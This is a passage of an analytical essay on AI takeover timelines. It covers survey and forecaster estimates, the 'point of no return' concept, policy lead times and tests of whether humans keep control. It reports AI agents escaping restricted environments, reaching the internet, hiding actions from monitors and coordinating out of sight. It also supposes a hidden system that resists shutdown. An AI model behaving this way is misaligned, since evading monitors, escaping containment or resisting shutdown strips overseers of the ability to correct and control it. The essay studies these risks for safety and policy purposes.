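Yudkowsky and Soares had also expected that an accident with a weaker AI might not lead to measures against superintelligence, and they were half right. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said there should be limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI now wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability, and says it would rather give up superintelligence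 than risk losing control of the future, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. This position goes well beyond treating the attack as an ordinary security problem. But OpenAI's statements don't themselves impose any limits, and they can't be attributed to the incidents alone, because METR's report and Christiano's lectures had come out in the meantime.

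The Apollo comparison is more convincing. OpenAI has mostly described containment and monitoring, which make it harder for a badly behaved model to do damage but don't explain why it behaves badly. OpenAI's August plans also included alignment research, but another model got onto the internet in September, and the Astra that OpenAI released in November was better at evading some of the monitoring.

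Visible accidents happened first, and they prompted action, faster from companies than from governments. OpenAI changed its practices in about a month. A shared limit on capability was still only a proposal on 30 November, 142 days after the attack began. If AI is progressing at twice its old pace, those 142 days were equivalent to more than nine months of progress at the old pace.

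## Surveys, prediction platforms and individual forecasters

The forecasters who changed their forecast dates in November are a small group, and most of them study AI risk for a living. Surveys reach many more people and usually produce later dates, but their answers were collected earlier, and their main questions are not about a takeover by 2029.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run it since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group published the fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, about one in ten, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

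The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog TheZvi, quotes this definition in *AI Impacts Survey* and calls it a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

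Respondents also estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too, yet this date is 56 years later than the one for tasks. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, says the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question is about when occupations could be automated, not when employers will automate them.

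A forecast with a late median can also include a substantial chance of early arrival. In the 2023 round, the combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) about AGI. It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AGI here means AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

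Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median would be later than 2050. (This is approximate, because the medians of two separate questions needn't combine exactly.)

The panel's questions are also easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario and later corrected it. The comment credits titotal with a full analysis of the error. The two numbers can differ widely, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving the scenario no chance.

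Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, has much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts have shortened from about fifty years to about five, even on questions that include robotics.

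| Survey or platform | Date of answers | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
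| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |

The dates span seventy years, and differences in the milestones explain only part of that range. AI Impacts' milestone includes physical work, so it should be harder to reach than the institute's AGI. Yet its date, 2042, is eight years earlier, even though its respondents answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. The choice of participants and the wording must also matter a good deal. Sarma and colleagues say that changing how one definition is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

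All these answers predate METR's November report on Anthropic. The AI Impacts answers are by far the most out of date, because the researchers gave them in the month that OpenAI released o1, whose 50% time horizon was 40 minutes. By the time AI Impacts published them, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, 24 times as long. The 2042 date is useful for comparing opinion in 2024 with opinion in 2016, but we can't use it to infer what the same people would say now.

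### What respondents say about extinction

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

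The standard wording of the survey question has no deadline, so the answers aren't forecasts for 2029. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that one version asks about the next hundred years, and that the different versions got similar answers in 2023. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over a hundred years, the risk in any three years would be about 0.3%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is even, but the respondents who expect human-level AI in the 2040s presumably put most of it well after 2029.

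Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the perspective of people who already worry about AI doom. If others who share his view also declined, the results overstate researchers' concern. With a response rate of one in ten, the effect could be large. If only 20% of the people who didn't reply would have given a risk of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, compared with 51% among those who replied. The true figure for the people who didn't reply is unknown, and it could also be higher than 51%.

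Most researchers also worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI-assisted misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, since a person can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something already happening.

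People who choose to attend events about AI risk give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% from an audience at Harvard, who were asked an adapted version of the question before the event. This is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, because the audience was self-selected and the question specified that AI development would be unimpeded.

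AI Impacts' respondents were evenly split on the pace of AI development in December 2024. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may have become more worried, but the surveys asked different questions, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

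### Individual forecasts of AI capability

Individuals' forecasts are often more recent than surveys, and some give a date and a probability for a clearly defined event. The table starts with the events closest to the research loop. NDTV reports former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner's forecast from a conference in October. Cunningham and colleagues cite the forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast is in The Long Game's show notes, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

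| Forecaster | Event | By when | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 50% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | Expects it, no number |
| Erdil | Ten years of AI progress in six months | November 2029 | 10–20% |
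| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | November 2027 | 1 in 3, without a slowdown |
| Turner | Superintelligence | October 2027 to April 2028 | "Could be", no number |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | Expects it, no number |
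| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |

In their debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil put the probability of AI better than any human expert at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Erdil's range for an intelligence explosion is almost the same, so the two forecasts are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo wrote in a post quoted by TheZvi that the explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all".

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than the labels "sceptic" and "alarmist" suggest. A one-in-five chance of AI that outperforms every human expert within about two years would count as an emergency in most fields. Both also put more probability on an early arrival than one would expect from the surveys' medians.

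### Individual forecasts of takeover and extinction

Fewer people put both a number and a date on losing control. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the risk of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at no less than 10%, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the series of interviews in which both spoke. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports a figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

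| Forecaster | Event | By when | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Point of no return or loss of control | End of 2027 | "Realistic possibility, although unlikely" |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | September 2027 | 4% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | September 2029 | 15% |
| Christiano, November | Takeover | November 2029 | "High risk" |
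| Williams | Extinction | September 2029 | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Hubinger | Extinction | September 2036 | Over 10% |
| Turner | Extinction | October 2036 | 1 in 3 |
| Tegmark | Loss of control | "Next few decades" | "Way above 50%", if the race is unfettered |
| Narayanan (Prakash) | Doom | 2050 | 0% |
| Christiano, November | Takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can | No date | About 50% |
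| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Hinton | Extinction | No date | 10–20% |
| Nanda | Extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Noah Smith, economist | Doom | No date | 0.1% |

Christiano's 15% and Williams's 70% are the only numerical estimates for an outcome of this kind by 2029. Williams's figure is conditional and third-hand; Klainerman, a mathematician, took it from a cryptocurrency news site. It is nearly five times as high as Christiano's, even though it is for extinction, which is a narrower event than loss of control. Christiano's figure is better supported, but he gave it two months before the evidence that led him to speak of a "high risk".

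His two September figures also imply that he expected the annual risk to grow. A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years. For the total to reach 15%, the annual risk has to average about 6% in the second and third years.

The same arithmetic shows that an undated probability gives little information about the risk by 2029. At a constant yearly risk, Irving's 50% implies about 19% over the next three years if it covers ten years, and about 4% if it covers fifty. Hubinger's and Turner's ten-year figures imply about 3% and 11% over three years. The true three-year figures could be much lower if most of the risk comes after superintelligence arrives, or higher if the forecasters expect it to arrive soon and the danger to pass once people have survived the transition.

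News reports can also change a forecast's deadline. In September Hubinger gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which has only about four years left. The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week, as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, and he was describing other people's beliefs.

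The sceptics' numbers have similar problems. Prakash Narayanan calls his chance of doom by 2050 "literally zero", but Shapira reports that he also sees a 5% chance that every human body will have been replaced by silicon by then. Some people would count that as doom. No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero by anything still gives zero. Smith's 0.1%, which appears in the title of another of Shapira's debates, can be revised in response to evidence, but it also has no date.

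### Who has been right so far

Expert panels have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. AI Impacts' respondents have also moved their date for high-level machine intelligence earlier in every round. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a series of changes in one direction suggests that their original dates were too late. This is weak evidence, because three changes would all go that way by chance one time in eight, and the first moved the date by only two years.

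Experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still be right that AI will take decades to replace professionals, particularly if scores continue to run ahead of performance on real work, as Naam argues.

Alarmed forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than *AI 2027* and that his own forecast was now "around 2030". The group's new model, from the end of December 2025, projected superintelligence in 2034. By November, the forecasters had returned to 2027 (see the section on scenarios). Either the December revision was a mistake or they have now overreacted, but nobody can yet say which, because even *AI 2027* didn't expect a superhuman coder before March 2027.

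Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. In 2025 he told Patel that AGI would take another three decades, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his forecast at 30 to 35 years or more before AI greatly speeds up economic growth. His median for full automation is now 2040, about 14 years away. The milestones differ, so the shift may be smaller than it looks, but some people who weren't already alarmed have also moved their forecasts earlier.

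METR's report was a common cause of the November changes. Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project named it as the biggest single source of theirs, and Christiano cited it along with advances in mathematics. In the interview with Patel that TheZvi reviews, Christiano said that a hypothetical risk had become "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months".

Mowshowitz found the report much less surprising. He thinks many people were updating late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. That is partly fair, though METR found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

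One older forecast could provide a better test. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts and superforecasters in August 2025 gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. METR's finding doesn't settle this, because it concerned index scores at one company and pointed to a doubling. A tripling would be a clear miss for most of those forecasters.

### Why there are so few track records

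Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 15% of the days they gave a 15% chance of rain. Nobody can do this for an AI takeover, which would happen at most once.

Even waiting until 2030 would tell us little about who had judged the risk correctly. Suppose we now think it equally likely that the right probability of takeover by then is 15% or 1%. If no takeover happens, the chance that 15% was right falls only from 50% to about 46%, because that outcome was likely under either figure. Capability forecasts are easier to test. If we take Kokotajlo's probability of AI better than any human expert by 2029 as 60% and Erdil's as 20%, and start with equal confidence in each, our confidence in Kokotajlo's figure falls to 33% if such AI hasn't arrived by then and rises to 75% if it has.

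When forecasters have no track records, people tend to go by how many of them agree. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. (Language models drafted most of their RAND text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) But the people who use these methods read many of the same reports. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high, it will have misled forecasters who use quite different methods.

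A standard formula shows how much shared information matters. If n forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With six forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 1.2. Six people who moved to 2027 after reading one report would then count for little more than one of them. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the correlation in November was probably high.

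Selection also biases the results. SMARTmania reports that Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the interviews with Irving and Nanda, found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. Most of those who agreed to be interviewed had something to say, and safety staff were over-represented. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because those companies publish less at the venues from which it draws respondents.

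That omission could make the survey's dates too late. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. The company researchers' views deserve attention because they see unreleased models. But they may have joined those companies because they already expected AI to advance quickly, and many own shares that would gain value if it did. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so the concern extends beyond people who expect an early explosion.

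Better information wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

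## What "too late" means and how to test it

Forecasts give a date for AI takeover. Anyone who wants to prevent it needs to know the earlier date after which their efforts can no longer help, and that date depends on what they plan to do.

### The day the risk can no longer be reduced

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that the date to worry about is the point of no return for people working on AI risk, which could come years before any AI visibly ran the world.

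Kokotajlo had kept explaining the idea to people who were planning careers. Suppose someone expects a takeover in ten years and trains for a job in which they will be useful after eight. If the outcome is settled after five years, the plan is worthless, even though they would be ready two years before the takeover. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made the same point about catastrophes in general. The effects of climate change, for example, are so delayed that the chance to prevent them can end long before they arrive.

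Kokotajlo described three ways this could happen with AI:

- A developer has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to give such a system the right aims. Others will soon build their own, and there isn't time to persuade them not to. The only defence against their AI would be another AI with the wrong aims. The conquest might take years, but people could no longer prevent it.
- Weaker AI systems spread through the economy and improve much faster than safety techniques. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.
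- AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people worried about AI have themselves fallen out or become worse at finding the truth.

Only the first of these needs a superhuman AI. In the other two, people lose their chance to intervene through money and politics, so no one could use a benchmark to see it coming.

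The political evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. The sale gave many more people a financial reason to oppose restrictions. But less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for laws that would restrict the company. This is some evidence that money had not already made a slowdown politically impossible, though asking for a law is much easier than passing one.

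### The falling ball

A reader objected in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, so it is not a fact about the world in the way that a takeover is. The reader asked when it becomes too late to stop a falling 1 kg ball from hitting the ground, which can't be answered without specifying what would be used to stop it.

Suppose they have a net that can stop a ball with momentum of up to X kg·m/s. The ball gains speed at 9.8 metres per second every second, so after t seconds its momentum is 9.8t, and the net works until

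t = X ÷ 9.8

A net rated at 49 kg·m/s works for the first five seconds, and one rated at 98 kg·m/s works for the first ten. The deadline depends on the net, so it makes no sense to work out the deadline first and then use it to choose a net.

Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had made clear that the point of no return was relative to a "we" with a certain amount of influence. The reader objected that influence is probably lost in many ways, so there may be no single date worth naming. The reader added that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of it was already gone. Some was lost when OpenAI was launched, for instance, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on AI alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he was measuring from the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that is gone, however much they had already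 lost.

Whether it is too late to intervene depends on the measure and on who can take it. A government that can cut the power to a data centre has a later deadline than a researcher who can only publish a warning. It may be too late to train a new generation of safety researchers from scratch but still early enough to improve security at AI companies.

The idea of a point of no return is still useful without an exact date. In the November post on timelines, TheZvi expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but thinks it helps to talk about such a point, much as people talk about the start of recursive self-improvement.

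Influence can also grow over time. Another commenter pointed out that people are now trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and will know more later. An international limit on training might be unenforceable today but workable once inspectors have a reliable way to check what chips are doing. The window for such a limit would open only then, and if AI progressed fast enough, it might already be too late for the limit to help.

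### The lead-time test

Let T be the date of the critical event, after which a measure can no longer do its job, and let L be the lead time, from the decision to take the measure until it works. The chance of being ready is

P(T > now + L)

A two-year measure begun in December 2026 would be ready in December 2028. If it has to be ready before AI is better than any human expert, its chance of being ready in time depends on the forecast. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of such AI before 2029, which leaves the measure about an 80% chance. Kokotajlo gives over 50%, which leaves it less than a 50% chance. Neither forecast makes the measure hopeless or certain to be ready in time.

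The same calculation works for other lead times. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, so a measure that needs just over a year also has a 35–65% chance of being ready first. Scott Alexander gives a slower forecast in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, with a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On those odds, a measure that takes eight years has an even chance of being ready first. He made this forecast before METR's November report and may now expect such AI sooner.

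Choosing the right critical event is harder than the arithmetic. A rule about how companies use AI in their own research has to be in place before a company hands that research over to AI, so T should be the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. There is more time to pass a rule that keeps human officials in government. Alexander puts only a 25% chance on AI doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance on it doing so within ten. Using one date for both rules would make at least one deadline badly wrong.

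We can roughly calculate how much delay reduces the chance that a measure will be ready in time. Suppose the critical event has a constant 30% chance of happening each year if it has not happened yet. A measure that takes two years and starts today has a 49% chance of being ready before the event (0.7 × 0.7). Starting six months later lowers that chance to 41%. If the measure starts today and every leading company delays progress by six weeks, the chance rises to 51%. A six-week pause can therefore help a slow measure, but much less than starting the measure promptly.

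These calculations treat the lead time L as known, and people usually underestimate it. L should include any time the enforcing agency needs after a law takes effect to hire inspectors, wait for the first reports and defend its decisions in court.

### Why being ready is not enough

A measure can be in place on time and still have no effect. A law might cover only models on public sale while the dangerous one is still inside the company, or it might require a report that nobody has the power to act on. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required risk reports and audits will have any real force. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53, alongside the policy it had written for itself. He thinks this shows that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

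A measure's value depends on both its chance of being ready in time and how much it would reduce the risk. For example, a hypothetical training pause might be almost certain to happen in time but reduce the risk of takeover by only 2%, while a law might have a 45% chance of being ready in time and reduce the risk by 40%. The law's expected reduction is 0.45 × 40%, or 18%, which is about nine times the pause's, even though the law will probably be too late.

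That comparison assumes, probably wrongly, that the danger is the same whether the critical event comes early or late. The section on the argument for takeover gave an example in which fast and slow progress were equally likely, with a 58% chance of takeover by 2029 if progress was fast and 1.2% if it was slow. A measure that is ready in time only if progress is slow would be ready half the time, but even if it worked perfectly, it would remove only about 2% of the total risk, because nearly all the risk is in the fast case, when the measure would arrive too late.

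Judging a slow measure by its chance of being ready can make it look much better than it is. Estimating the benefit separately for early and late dates, and then averaging, corrects this. A slow measure could still be valuable against a gradual handover of control, where the danger lasts much longer.

### How long measures have taken so far

Past measures give some idea of realistic lead times. In the table, each lead time runs from the event or proposal that led to the measure until the measure took effect.

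| Measure | Clock starts | Takes effect | Time taken | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause in training | Incident on 20 September 2026 | 20–25 September | Five days at most | No |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Decision by 26 October 2026 | November | Probably weeks | No |
| White House accord on superintelligence | Amodei's first call for coordination, 12 September 2026 | Signed 29 September | 17 days to signing | No |
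| US–China channel for reporting AI incidents | Announced 25 September 2026 | — | — | No |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | About 22 months | Yes |
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | August 2026 | Over 5 years | Yes |

The 17-day figure may understate how long the accord took, because officials and companies could have been negotiating before Amodei published his essay. Announcing the China channel is only a first step. It will reduce risk once both governments have people answering it and are willing to admit to incidents.

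Accounts also differ slightly on when OpenAI's pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start on 20 September, the day a model got onto the internet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI decided to pause within hours of a 25 September disclosure about agents on government websites. OpenAI may have stopped some work first and the rest later. On either account, it paused less than a week after the model got onto the internet.

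Companies can therefore act within days, while binding laws have taken from one year to more than five. If legislators began a new law this month, it would take effect around December 2027 at California's pace, in October 2028 at New York's, and in early 2032 at the EU's. Only the December 2027 date has a reasonable chance of coming before AI that outperforms top experts, according to the November forecasts.

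But the record may make governments look slower than they need to be. Legislators added rules for models like the ones behind ChatGPT only after the original EU proposal, so they spent part of the five years on other matters. The European Commission can already use its powers, and New York's law is only weeks from taking effect. Legislatures can also move much faster in an emergency, when most of their members fear the same thing. In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion, eight days after the Senate's majority leader introduced his first version. Sending out money is easier than inspecting data centres, however.

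The content of the existing laws is a bigger limitation. The California and New York laws make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither limits how capable a model can be. The EU can go further and restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it has much less power over a system that an American company uses only for its own research.

Companies can adopt voluntary measures quickly, but they can also drop them quickly. One such measure is Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to improve future ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions to slow down as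 problems arise.

Some voluntary steps may shorten the lead time of later ones. In *AI #188*, TheZvi puts the accord's "morally binding" status in quotation marks, but reports that the accord gave the companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. An agreement in 2027 could then build on existing meetings and draft standards.

### Signs that there is still time

For some measures, people can check directly whether it is already too late. The table lists four observations and how they would count.

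| Question | Evidence that there is still time | Evidence that it may be too late |
|---|---|---|
| Can people shut systems down? | Staff stop a system without warning and it stays off | It keeps running somewhere, or gets people to restart it |
| Do companies keep to pauses? | They keep pauses that cost them something, and outsiders can confirm it | They restart early or move the same work elsewhere |
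| Can governments see internal models? | Inspectors can test a model whether or not the company agrees | Officials find out only what the company chooses to tell them |
| Has anyone stolen model weights? | The developer controls every copy | A thief, or the AI itself, has a copy that the developer can't delete |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

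The evidence on shutdown is the most encouraging. In September OpenAI stopped training its frontier models and using them internally, and the models stayed off until the company restarted them. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them break out, move between systems and reach the live internet. But OpenAI said agents could not "trivially exploit" any of the routes to the internet "while concealing their activity from our monitors".

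OpenAI's off-switch works, but its staff could still fail to notice when they need to use it. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on a review they had carried out earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every such weakness in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

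The evidence on pauses is weaker. OpenAI had promised not to resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards. It decided for itself when it had met that condition and announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed.

Anthropic's delay is longer. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will not begin pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work and is moving over a hundred more people. But smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time.

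Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the pause happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, won't see when training starts, and have to trust the company's judgement of when its security is good enough. The blog accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is good evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show how much progress Anthropic gave up. The company also kept releasing products it had already trained.

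Governments see internal models mainly when companies let them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its arrangements with the US and British government testing bodies as voluntary agreements. These agreements have been useful. For example, the American testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique in an attack that took over the agent's computer session about half the time.

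Access can also disappear for political reasons. TheZvi reported at the start of October that the White House was cutting off the UK AI Security Institute, and two weeks later, in *AI #190*, that the institute had regained access. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access either. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that company policy still determines who gets in. TheZvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept its promise of such access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

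That is discouraging for a measure that needs inspectors inside the companies by next spring. But a law could require inspection, so this isn't evidence that it has become impossible.

The companies' precautions show that they take the theft of model weights seriously. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the weights better. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical listening device, according to TheZvi. None of this shows that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. But a careful thief would leave little trace, so the lack of a public report is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

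The theft of an Anthropic model would be a point of no return for the company's safeguards on that model, but much less so for efforts to control computing power. Anthropic could no longer stop the stolen model by switching off its own servers, and a promise to delay releasing it would achieve little. Governments could still restrict the chips needed to run many copies, and the police could still seize computers.

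### Could control already be gone?

When Lifland wrote in November that humanity might lose control within three to twelve months, a pseudonymous poster called janus asked, "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?" The question, which TheZvi reproduces, may not have been entirely serious, but it is fair because Kokotajlo's argument allows for a point of no return that nobody notices.

"We would have noticed" is a poor argument. For months, OpenAI trained models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and it found this out only after the attack on Hugging Face, according to TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

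What "too late" means depends on who has lost control of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as a matter of degree that depends on who holds it and at what level. On this definition, people have long been losing some control to systems far below superintelligence, even when no AI gained any. In July, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents and then regained it. That was a real loss, but at a much lower level than humanity losing control of its future.

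The most literal version of the claim is that some AI system can now prevent people from shutting it down. OpenAI's September pause is evidence against this, since it came after the supposed loss in August and nothing prevented it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such a system would have been to allow the pause. Suppose we start with a 5% probability that one exists. If it would have had a 90% chance of blocking the pause, the probability falls to about 0.5%. If it was waiting for a better time to act and would have had a 95% chance of allowing a short pause, the probability falls only to 4.8%.

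A better test would therefore be an action that a hidden system must prevent to protect itself, since an 11-day pause would do it little harm. Staff could permanently delete a model and its backups, or retrain it from an earlier version, without telling any AI system beforehand. They could also compare a data centre's electricity use with its records of which jobs were running, using meters and software that the suspected system can't reach. Repeated success would make the claim much less likely, while unexplained computing or a deleted model that turned up elsewhere would support it. No test could rule out a system that anticipates everything and never shows itself, but there would be no evidence for such a system either.

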